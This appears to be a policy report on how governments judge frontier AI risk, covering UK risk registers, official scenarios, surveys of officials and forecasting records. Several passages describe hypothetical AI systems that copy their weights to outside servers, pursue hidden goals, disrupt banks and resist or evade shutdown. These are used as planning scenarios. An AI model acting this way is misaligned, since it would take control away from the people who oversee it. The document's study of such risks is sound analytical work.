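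The argument against compulsion is that it could produce less information, and later. A law can oblige a company to hand over documents, but it can't easily make an engineer volunteer that the official test missed something. If a disclosure might lead to a fine, lawyers will read it first. Voluntary work has also moved quickly. The nuclear-risk tests at Anthropic began in April 2024, more than two years before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and led the company and the government to develop safeguards together. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. If AISI became an inspectorate, companies might be less open with its scientists.

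Whether voluntary or compulsory access works better depends on which companies would cooperate voluntarily, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that under a voluntary system a cooperative company reveals 90% of what an evaluator needs and an uncooperative one reveals nothing, while under compulsion every company reveals 60%. Voluntary access then gives more information on average as long as more than two-thirds of companies cooperate. If four out of five do, it gives 72%. But a minister is less interested in the average than in the most dangerous model, and a company with something to hide is more likely to refuse to cooperate. If that company has the most dangerous model, compulsion is much better, because the evaluator gets 60% of what it needs from the company instead of nothing.

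AISI's 17 days without access make a weaker case for compulsory access than they seem to. The companies were responding to a request from their own government. A British law would have made them choose between that request and the law, and they might have responded by releasing the model later in Britain, or not at all. Compulsory access works best for a government whose market or territory a developer can't do without, which means the United States, China and, to a lesser extent, the EU.

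A government can also make some disclosures compulsory and leave the rest to cooperation. IFP recommends focusing legal duties on risk management and incidents, while companies share more of their technical knowledge voluntarily. CSET suggests that a body such as CAISI could receive sensitive reports and pass them to the agencies that need them, but warns that too much secrecy would keep outside experts from helping. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal models. If it had been in force, the Commerce Department would probably have learned of the OpenAI incident within three days, but CAISI would still have needed the company's permission to test the model.

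## Official risk assessments and statements

Expert bodies give most of their advice in private, so outsiders who want to know how a government sees AI usually start with what it publishes. These documents are easy to misread, partly because a few specialists often write them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes an AI system that secretly resists human control, but carries a notice at the top that it is not a statement of policy. It shows that some officials in London have thought hard about loss of control, though the Prime Minister may never have read it.

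Officials also write with an audience in mind. In *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, Duley treats the US intelligence agencies' unclassified report of March 2026 as a preview of arguments about domestic policy. For example, a warning that foreign hackers can prepare attacks on American infrastructure strengthens the case for tougher cybersecurity rules. The agencies may well believe the warning, but a reader can't tell how much space they would have given it if nobody wanted those rules.

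Secrecy limits what these documents can show, as it does with the indices. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) merges many of its most sensitive risks into groups and shows only each group's average score.

### Statements that cost something

A government can make almost any claim about AI risk if nobody can hold it to that claim. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes a 2025 speech by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said the Commission now expected this within a year. Because the forecast has a date, she risks a little of her reputation on it, but "approach human reasoning" is so vague that critics would struggle to prove the forecast wrong.

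Spending is harder to fake than a statement of concern. When the British government pledged another £240 million to AISI in 2025, it gave up the chance to spend that money on something more popular. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million. If the Commission believes its president's forecast, its next budget should contain much more for monitoring AI.

New legal powers also put pressure on a government to act, because critics can ask why it has not used them. A government can create similar pressure without spending money or passing a law by announcing which test result would lead it to restrict a model, since people would notice if that result came in and it did nothing.

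Costly commitments can still come from a poor understanding of the risks. Governments spend heavily on data centres because they hope for economic growth, so a hundred million pounds for testing dangerous models is better evidence of concern about severe risks than a billion pounds for chips.

### The UK's National Risk Register

A risk register is an official list of national risks, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely ones. It then estimates the chance of this scenario occurring within a set period and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

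Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this system excludes severe AI risks by definition. They object to its two-year horizon for emerging risks, its minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year, and its treatment of AI as a *chronic* risk, meaning a long-term problem such as climate change rather than a sudden emergency. But their sources for the two-year horizon and the minimum likelihood are from 2018 and 2021. The older rules appear in an internal guide released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), and the current ones in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

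| Rule | Older internal guide | Published guide, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two years | Two years for malicious risks, five for others |
| Minimum likelihood | 1 in 100,000 in the next year, or evidence that attackers have the intent and the capability | None given; the lowest score covers anything below 0.2% |
| Risks with too little evidence | Set aside for later review | Not mentioned |
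| Chronic risks | Assessed in the same system, as a rise or fall over a set period | Assessed separately; departments must also show how they worsen sudden emergencies |

The minimum likelihood may survive in the classified assessment, but it would exclude less than its critics fear. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% within five years. Spread evenly, that is

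1 − (1 − 0.215)^(1/5) ≈ 4.7% a year

or about 4,700 times the minimum. The panel was not asked about harm to Britain in particular, but the margin is enormous. Even the lowest of the tournament forecasts for hundreds of millions of deaths, 0.01% by 2030, would reach the minimum if spread over ten years. (The older guide gets its own threshold wrong at one point. It converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million.)

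The rule about evidence was probably a bigger obstacle. It let officials set aside risks they lacked the evidence to assess, which will include any AI disaster that has never happened.

Another weakness is that the impact scale's top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000 in the 2025 register. An accident that killed 2,000 people and a disaster that killed 20 million would therefore get the same score for deaths, and planners could not tell from the matrix that the second killed 10,000 times as many people.

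### One scenario under these rules

Suppose officials are assessing the risk that an AI company's unreleased model copies itself onto rented servers, disrupts several banks and resists shutdown. They believe no current model could do this but one may be able to in about three years. They put the chance of such an incident at 0.3% within two years and 12% within five (both figures are invented).

Under the older two-year rule, the risk is well above the minimum but scores only 2 out of 5 for likelihood. The current rule's longer five-year period is an improvement, and under it the risk scores 4, the same as a pandemic.

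If a hostile state stole the same model and released it deliberately, the risk would count as malicious. Officials would then look only two years ahead, and the score would fall back to 2, assuming the same chances. The UK government says it uses the shorter period because malicious threats change much more quickly. That is a good reason to update the assessment often, but it doesn't justify ignoring a capability that officials expect in year three.

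A department could also make the scenario milder before anyone scored it, by discarding highly unlikely versions. It might keep a version with a week of banking disruption and drop the one in which nobody regains control. Under the older guide, officials could then have left out the milder version too, because its effects resembled those of a more likely risk, such as an ordinary cyberattack on a bank.

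Most importantly, if officials file the whole scenario under "artificial intelligence", it becomes part of a chronic risk and gets no score. This makes sense for job losses or the slow spread of misinformation, but little sense for an escaped model, which fits the government's own definition of an *acute* risk, meaning a discrete event that requires a sudden emergency response. The published rules don't prevent a department from proposing an escaped model as an acute risk.

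The register's defenders can reply that its purpose is emergency planning, and that hospitals need generators whether a storm or an AI system cuts the power. The government plans for consequences that different emergencies share because it cannot foresee every cause. This approach works well for the first few days. After that the cause matters more, since a storm passes, while an AI system that is still running could cut the power again.

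The new duty to show how AI worsens sudden emergencies partly answers an earlier complaint from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The think tank had pointed out that the 2023 register left AI out of its acute risks, although AI could worsen accidents and cyberattacks. The duty suits risks that AI amplifies, but it may do less for a risk that would not exist without AI, because there may be no existing entry to add it to.

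### One government, several views

The UK government assesses AI separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025. The entry on AI concentrates on frontier models and covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and an arms race. It mentions bioweapons briefly and loss of control not at all. It states that the computing power used to train AI models "is currently doubling every 3-4 months", citing a report from 2023. Ministers plan to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

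The British government has considered loss of control, although someone who read only this entry and the register would probably conclude otherwise. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that already includes them.

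The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* with AISI and the science department, and published it in June 2026. The report describes five possible worlds in 2030, which differ in six respects, such as how capable AI is, how secure it is and how far countries cooperate. AI progress slows in two of these worlds, continues in two and accelerates sharply in the fifth, called "Take-Off".

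In "Take-Off", the leading system has picked up hidden goals during training and controls critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights to an outside server, but people under pressure to win an arms race dismiss the concern. In "Open Frontier", one of the scenarios where progress slows, rogue systems still occasionally gather resources and evade shutdown. The authors evidently understand that slower progress would not remove the danger, and they warn of harms that are "potentially even existential" if governments do not intervene.

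For the first edition, drafted in 2023, officials took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five worlds. The 2026 edition added a sixth uncertainty, about job losses, and rewrote all the narratives.

*AI Scenarios 2030* gives no probabilities for its scenarios because, the Government Office for Science argues, the future of AI involves a kind of uncertainty that calculation cannot resolve. This avoids false precision, but it also lets a department plan for whichever scenario it finds most convenient. Policy teams are left to work out for themselves what they would measure to tell which scenario is approaching. Mengesha and colleagues therefore see the register as useful for planning but missing the worst AI scenarios, and *AI Scenarios 2030* as including those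 scenarios without establishing what the government must be able to do.

The new register appeared 29 days after these scenarios and still listed AI among the chronic risks. According to the UK Defence Journal, the minister who presented it warned that AI brings threats "if it is weaponised by criminals against us". That warning does not cover an AI system that escapes human control. The public documents show a gap between expertise and authority. Some British officials plainly understand the risk of losing control, but their analysis had not changed the government's main list of emergencies or the way a senior minister described the danger.

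### American and Chinese documents

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and the Government Office for Science describes American policy as having moved from prioritising safety to putting growth first. But Mengesha and colleagues cite the same plan as an example of a government updating its incident-response plans for AI, which the title doesn't suggest. Those updates alone might make the government seem better prepared than it is, since CAISI was still short of money more than a year after the plan was published.

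China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, which is good evidence that officials who work on AI standards know about the risk. It is weaker evidence that the people who would decide whether to stop a training run know about it, because the institutes that study such risks cannot give orders.

Negele and colleagues report that the US government presents itself as being in an AI race, while Chinese official rhetoric emphasizes economic benefits more than winning. The tone of a national strategy is a poor guide to what its leaders believe about the risks, because it may be chosen to influence rivals, voters or investors. A Chinese government that wanted to race would have reason to talk about hospitals and factories to avoid alarming Washington. An American president who privately feared loss of control might still promise victory to voters and investors.

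### Europe's preparedness for AGI

Instead of interpreting speeches, one can ask whether a government has the staff and institutions to follow AI. Negele and colleagues, mostly researchers at RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, did this for Europe. They reviewed about 300 publications between July and November 2025. They judged it plausible that AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

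They assessed Europe's preparedness by its strategic awareness, its competitive position, and the quality of its plans. *Strategic awareness* is the ability to track what frontier AI can do, study its effects on society, recognise threats to national security, and know where rivals stand. They found it limited in continental Europe and considerably better in Britain.

Their evidence is mainly about institutions. They estimate that at least 300 people work on AI policy and strategic awareness in AISI and the British science department. AISI also has a team that tracks warning signals and briefs decision-makers. The EU AI Office began with less than half of AISI's initial funding and has no mandate for defence or national security. France's institute does have a security mandate, but critics worry about rivalry among the bodies that form it. Germany has AI units in the Chancellery and at least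 five ministries, but no equivalent of AISI.

On the third dimension, Negele and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI strategies are increasingly ambitious but are not keeping pace with global competition, and are too poorly integrated to deal with AGI. They recommend that the Commission's president order a report on AGI preparedness.

The finding about strategic awareness is plausible, but the method cannot fully establish it because nobody tested what European officials know. Ministers could ignore excellent briefings from 300 staff, and a German chancellor could learn a good deal from one well-informed adviser. The core review covered only publications in English, so it may have missed some French and German work, and the figure of 300 comes from a source in the British government. The research also ended nine months before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The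 study does provide good evidence that many European governments would have few people to call if a company reported a dangerous result.

### How to read an official statement

Researchers can study political debate more systematically by *coding* it, or sorting speeches and documents into categories under fixed rules. The results depend heavily on the categories chosen. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in March that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress with transformative impacts". A scheme that counted mentions of transformative AI would give this answer full marks. A better scheme would award separate points for explaining how harm could happen, describing the uncertainty and committing the government to action.

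The same questions work for a single passage, such as Jarvis's answer about loss of control, which includes the sentence "The AI Risk Register includes AI-loss-of control scenarios."

| Question | Jarvis's answer |
|---|---|
| Who is speaking, and to whom? | A Cabinet Office minister, to an MP |
| Does it answer the question? | Not directly; the MP asked about the next National Risk Register |
| Does it explain how the harm could happen? | No |
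| Does it give a likelihood or describe the uncertainty? | No |
| Does it commit money, powers or a deadline? | No |
| Does it name evidence that would change the policy? | No; it says only that the government keeps all risks under review |
| Could someone check it? | Yes; a parliamentary committee could ask to see the science department's register |

The answer does badly on most of these questions but has some value on the last one. Ministers who mislead Parliament can lose their jobs, so Jarvis had a strong reason to be accurate about what the register contains. The sentence is therefore good evidence that officials in the science department have written loss-of-control scenarios, but it gives almost no indication that Jarvis could explain one. A useful follow-up question would be which minister must act if one of those scenarios begins, and what legal powers that minister has.

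## Surveys, experiments and forecasting records of officials

Jarvis could truthfully tell Parliament that a risk register includes loss of control even if he couldn't explain how it might happen. Researchers can find out what officials know more directly by questioning them, giving them evidence and watching how they use it, or comparing their forecasts with later events. This research has covered many more mayors, legislators and intelligence analysts than ministers, and very little of it is about severe AI risks.

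### What officials say they know

Early in 2026 the polling company Yonder asked 102 of Britain's 650 MPs which argument against wider use of AI would most persuade MPs. According to Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), 31% chose fraud and abuse. Another 29% chose the argument that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible harm in ways nobody can predict, and 17% chose the loss of middle-income jobs.

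Teneo is a consultancy that helps companies win arguments, and its question was about persuasion. An MP who thinks talk of irreversible harm is nonsense could still have picked it as the argument most likely to work on colleagues. The poll suggests that severe harm from AI is a respectable subject in Westminster, but it isn't evidence that MPs understand the subject.

An earlier poll came closer to asking about understanding. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov conducted for an AI policy network, 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) gives the sample as 108. Even if those MPs were a random sample, the share of all MPs who felt they understood the implications could plausibly have been from 16% to 30%. The poll is also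 out of date, because about half of today's MPs first entered Parliament at the 2024 election.

The largest surveys cover American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and a second sample of 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials served counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew the samples at random, but the description of the method gives no response rate, so it's hard to know how much respondents differ from non-respondents.

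Just over half of the officials (the paper gives both 52% and 54%) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. But Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the specific effects that officials expected from AI, such as more surveillance or fewer jobs. Officials became clearly more negative only on a broad question about AI's overall impact up to 2100, where negative views rose from 35% to 55%. They seem to have become more worried about AI, and keener to regulate it, without changing their views on how it would cause harm.

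State legislators have more power over AI companies, but they are harder to survey. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited all 7,355 of them in late 2021 and received 129 replies, or about 2%. Of those who replied, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The respondents resembled state legislators as a whole in chamber, sex and years of service, though somewhat more of them were Republicans. They may still have been mostly people who already cared about AI.

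In the survey, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI's social and ethical risks, but Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Legislators who agree that a technology is dangerous may therefore still refuse to fund expert bodies to study it.

More recent American surveys measure officials' use of AI more than their knowledge of its risks. In March 2026, 40 of the 132 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered a poll. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most respondents used AI in their legislative work, but that there was confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so. In a MissionSquare Research Institute survey of 2,000 state and local government employees, 46% used AI tools at work and 17% used them every day.

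Almost all of this evidence consists of opinions and self-ratings. There seems to be no published test of whether legislators or ministers know basic facts about frontier AI, such as that a company can't recall model weights after publishing them. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for such a test, because an official who has read several safety evaluations may feel badly informed after seeing how much is unknown, while a colleague who has read none may feel confident. If that is common, the 30% of local officials who felt adequately informed may include some of those who know least.

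### How officials respond to evidence

Experiments on other subjects support this suspicion. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to compare policymakers with researchers and with practitioners, who work on policy but don't make the final decisions. Each group predicted the results of development programmes and then saw results from studies. The policymakers initially expected better results and were more certain of their predictions, although they reported knowing less about the programmes.

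When participants saw the results, they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is. For example, one evaluation might find that a safeguard blocks 80% of attacks, with an interval from 75% to 85%. Another might find the same rate for a second safeguard, but with an interval from 40% to 98%. An official who treats the two results alike will trust the second safeguard too much.

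If ministers respond to AI evaluations in the same way, a reassuring result will change their minds more than an alarming one of equal quality. But development programmes are meant to do good, so the participants may have been hoping they would succeed. A minister reading about a cyberattack would have no such hope. The experiments also measured beliefs rather than decisions.

Political views can also distort how officials read numbers. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals*, ran experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. In one, staff interpreted the same figures less accurately when they were presented as evidence about minimum wages than when they were presented as results for a skin cream. Their choices also depended on whether the experimenters described outcomes as gains or losses, even though their job was to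 give impartial advice based on evidence.

A further experiment suggested that discussion among colleagues can reduce some of these biases. This is more encouraging for a committee with varied views than for a group of officials who all want their country to win the AI race. Those officials might spot an error in a study of bacteria but miss the same error in a report that their country's leading AI company has built a safe model.

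The most hopeful evidence comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 municipalities through their national confederation for *How Research Affects Policy*. In one experiment, mayors and other municipal officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they learned the findings. They also valued studies with larger samples more, so they gave some weight to the quality of evidence, unlike the participants who largely ignored confidence intervals.

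A second experiment tracked what mayors did. Researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities were then 10 percentage points more likely than the others to send such letters. This is an impressive difference for a short information session, and because the group was chosen at random, the information likely caused it.

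But sending letters is a very easy policy to adopt. The letters cost little, raise money for the mayor's own budget and have no powerful opponents, and the mayor can stop sending them the next year. An order to stop a training run has none of these advantages. Hjort and colleagues' finding shows that lack of information can be the main obstacle to a good decision when there are few others, but we can't infer from it how a president would respond to a clear warning that the country's largest company disputed.

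A trial with information about AI itself gives less reason for optimism. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Some offices received facts from experts, and others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the researchers' partner think tank.

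Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. If 5 in 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would have brought the number to fewer than 7. The experiment did not measure whether the legislators learned anything.

In the trial, offices in well-resourced legislatures responded more than those in legislatures that meet briefly and have few staff. Schiff and Schiff call this a dilemma (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024), because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. Sending more information to everyone could therefore widen the gap between strong and weak legislatures.

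In-person briefings can go much deeper. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that 126 of the group's first 140 briefings went directly to parliamentarians rather than only to their staff. An earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that one in three of those briefed agreed to support a public statement about the risk of extinction.

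ControlAI treats a public stance as evidence that a lawmaker understands the problem. Signing carries some political risk, and the group's success shows that many parliamentarians will listen to an argument about severe AI risk. But a 45-minute briefing from one side can persuade someone who could not state the opposing case, and nobody assigned the briefings at random or tested the lawmakers afterwards. The MPs who accepted an invitation may also have been the easiest to convince.

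### How to score a forecast

Forecasts allow a harder test, because a confident manner or a well-read staff does not improve the score. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. (Some tournaments use a version that is twice as large.)

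Suppose two ministries, Trade and Interior, answer the same three questions in January about the coming year. All the questions and figures are invented.

| Question | What happened | Trade's forecast | Trade's score | Interior's forecast | Interior's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a developer publish the weights of a model that can do a set list of hacking tasks? | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
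| Will a named foreign developer match the leading American model on a set test? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Will an AI system cause a power cut that affects more than a million people? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | | | **0.163** | | **0.272** |

Both ministries leaned the right way on the first and third questions and the wrong way on the second. Interior's forecasts were closer to the truth than Trade's on two of the three questions, but it did worse overall because it put 90% on the wrong answer to the second. It would have scored slightly better by saying 50% each time. That error would matter to a minister who had delayed a safety rule because of the 90% forecast.

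Three forecasts can't establish calibration, which requires many forecasts at similar probabilities. If Interior says 90% about a hundred events, about 90 of them should happen. If only 70 do, it is overconfident, and if 99 do, it is underconfident. Ten such forecasts would still be too few, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave ten unrelated events a 90% chance each would see eight or fewer happen about a quarter of the time.

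Besides calibration, forecasters need *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If 30% of the events that a ministry is asked about happen, and it says 30% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the minister know which events to expect.

### Canadian, American and British records

Canada has one of the best published records. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

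The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their words implied, and the gap was larger for forecasts that mattered more to policy. A minister could therefore receive a weaker warning than the analyst's knowledge justified.

In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts and got similar results from the 2,013 whose wording they could translate into numbers. The other 44% were too vague to translate, so a government can't check how accurate they were.

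The Canadian analysts also wrote their own questions. In one example in Policy Options, they judged it "very unlikely", which counted as a 10% chance, that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. Most countries don't start wars in a given six months, so an analyst can score well on many forecasts like this. The figures show real skill, but perhaps less convincingly than if somebody else had chosen the questions.

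Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested national security officials from many NATO and partner countries and found the opposite problem, strong overconfidence. Friedman's participants judged uncertainty on their own, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished intelligence reports, whose writers had professional reasons to be careful. It matters whether the minister receives a written assessment or a senior official's quick opinion.

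In the United States, much of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments funded by an intelligence research agency. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The participants were volunteers with above-average intelligence and political knowledge, so the results show what a government could learn from good forecasters but don't measure how well American officials forecast.

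American intelligence agencies also ran a *prediction market*, in which staff traded on future events and the price served as a probability. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with 99 forecasts from 41 ordinary intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. The reports rarely gave numbers, so experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities that the wording implied.

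A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, pointed out that those same analysts had also given personal forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's. These forecasts resembled the numbers the analysts had attributed to the reports, so the analysts may partly have read their own opinions into the text. The dispute would probably not have arisen if the reports had contained probabilities.

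According to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts. *Assessing estimative accuracy* states that the US intelligence community has never systematically evaluated the accuracy of its estimates, although it grades how analysts write reports and investigates prominent failures. Studying only the failures gives an unfairly bad impression of accuracy, and a government can't use it to work out how often its warnings are right.

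The British government has run an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar since April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies use it to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* explains that they can vote for one another's comments and that they forecast anonymously, so a junior official can contradict a senior one without risking their career.

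The platform has been useful at least once. In October 2020 its users rated the risk of jihadist activity in Mozambique higher than officials had thought. This led others to look more closely, and events later proved the users right. But one success doesn't show how accurate the platform is overall, and the British government does not seem to have published that information.

### From ordinary events to unprecedented ones

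Skill at forecasting elections and border clashes may not carry over to AI. Some evidence comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Metaculus responded to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance by citing a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, which it argued was clearly better than a coin flip. The score is only slightly better, since someone who gave the correct answer a probability of 55% every time would do about as well.

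*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that the Metaculus community scored 0.126 across all subjects, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 65% every time. The community's worse score on AI questions may reflect harder questions, and the timing of the forecasts also affects the score. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a ministry with a good record on foreign elections will predict the next AI model's capabilities equally well.

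Some philosophers and economists, including John Maynard Keynes, doubted that anyone can assign a probability to a unique event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, reply that every event is unique in some way and that better forecasters, training and statistics can improve geopolitical forecasts. This reply works well for trade deals, which have many precedents, but less well for loss of control over an AI system that can improve itself, which has no close precedent.

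Rare events also expose a weakness in the Brier score. Suppose the true chance of a severe AI disaster in a given year is 1%, and one ministry says 1% while another says 0.1%. A forecaster's long-run average score is

(stated probability − true probability)² + true probability × (1 − true probability)

The first ministry's expected score is 0.0099, and the second's is 0.0099 + 0.000081, or about 0.00998. The second ministry has underestimated the danger tenfold, yet its score is less than 1% worse. In most decades the disaster would not happen, and the second ministry would then score slightly better than the first. A good forecasting record therefore can't show that a government has the right view of catastrophic risk.

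Officials can partly avoid this problem by forecasting the steps that would come before a disaster. They could ask whether a model will pass a specified hacking test by June, whether a developer will report that a model copied itself without permission, or whether the next evaluation will find that models recognise tests more often. These events happen often enough for forecasts of them to be scored, and a ministry that is repeatedly surprised by them has a poor grasp of the trend. AI questions have already been tried on Cosmic Bazaar, in a joint project. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* page describes the project.

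A ministry could have a perfect record on such steps, correctly predicting every hacking score, and still be wrong about whether defenders would cope. That depends on power companies, police and the public as much as on the model.

### Whether leaders use forecasts

Officials also have to convey forecasts clearly to the person who decides. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30%. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in a written report only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, and Kennedy resented not being warned more clearly.

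A number would have prevented that misunderstanding, but many decision-makers don't ask for one. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why American intelligence reports did not regularly use crowd forecasts. The main obstacles were leaders' lack of interest in probabilities, ignorance of what the forecasting platforms could do, and bureaucratic politics, since an analyst gains little by citing a crowd that disagrees with their own agency.

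Leaders may have sensible reasons for their lack of interest. A minister told there is a 15% chance of a dangerous release still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. An adviser who explains what would happen next and what could be done about it may help more. Probabilities are most useful when the minister has already decided what level would trigger action.

Riehle's *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* describes judging an intelligence report by whether it followed professional standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. A report can do well on one of these and badly on another. The 30% estimate for the Bay of Pigs may have been reasonable, but it made no difference because it never reached Kennedy in a form he understood. Forecasting records measure only accuracy, so even the Canadian results don't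 show that the forecasts improved ministers' decisions.

### Governments without a record

Published evidence about how well officials forecast comes mainly from the United States and Canada, and most of that evidence concerns geopolitics. Britain has polls of its MPs and a forecasting platform without public scores. No comparable polls, knowledge tests or forecasting records are widely known for China's leaders, the European Commission or most smaller states, although some may exist in other languages or in classified files. Friedman's test included officials from many countries but was not designed to assess their governments.

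As with the readiness indices, this gap in the public evidence is less informative about China than about the European Union, which publishes a great deal about how it prepares its decisions. Von der Leyen's forecast about AI and human reasoning is too vague to score. But staff at the EU AI Office could start a record that can be scored now, without new legal powers, by writing down a probability for each result they expect from next year's evaluations.

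## Crisis exercises and capability audits

An official with an excellent forecasting record may still not know who can order a data centre to switch off a dangerous model. Governments can look for such gaps before a crisis by running exercises and audits. In a *tabletop exercise*, officials talk through an unfolding scenario and decide what to do. In a *capability audit*, assessors check whether a government could carry out specified actions in a given scenario, who would do so, and under which legal power.

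### Planning for actions instead of predictions

Most audits of this kind rely on *capability-based planning*, which comes from defence and homeland security. Planners look for actions that would help in many possible emergencies, so they don't have to agree on which emergency is most likely. The choice of scenarios still affects the results. The US government once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, but 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list.

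Mengesha and colleagues, who criticised the British risk register, adapted this approach to AI in August 2026. To limit bias, they choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. They start with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class they pick three features with two values each and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether few or many actors have the system, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. When several scenarios fit the same combination, they prefer the more severe. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

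They then list capabilities, each of which pairs a function with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make up the ability to cut off a model that people are already using. The list has 65 such pairs. Raters assess each one in each scenario on five criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
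| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would its use cause? | 1 to 3 |

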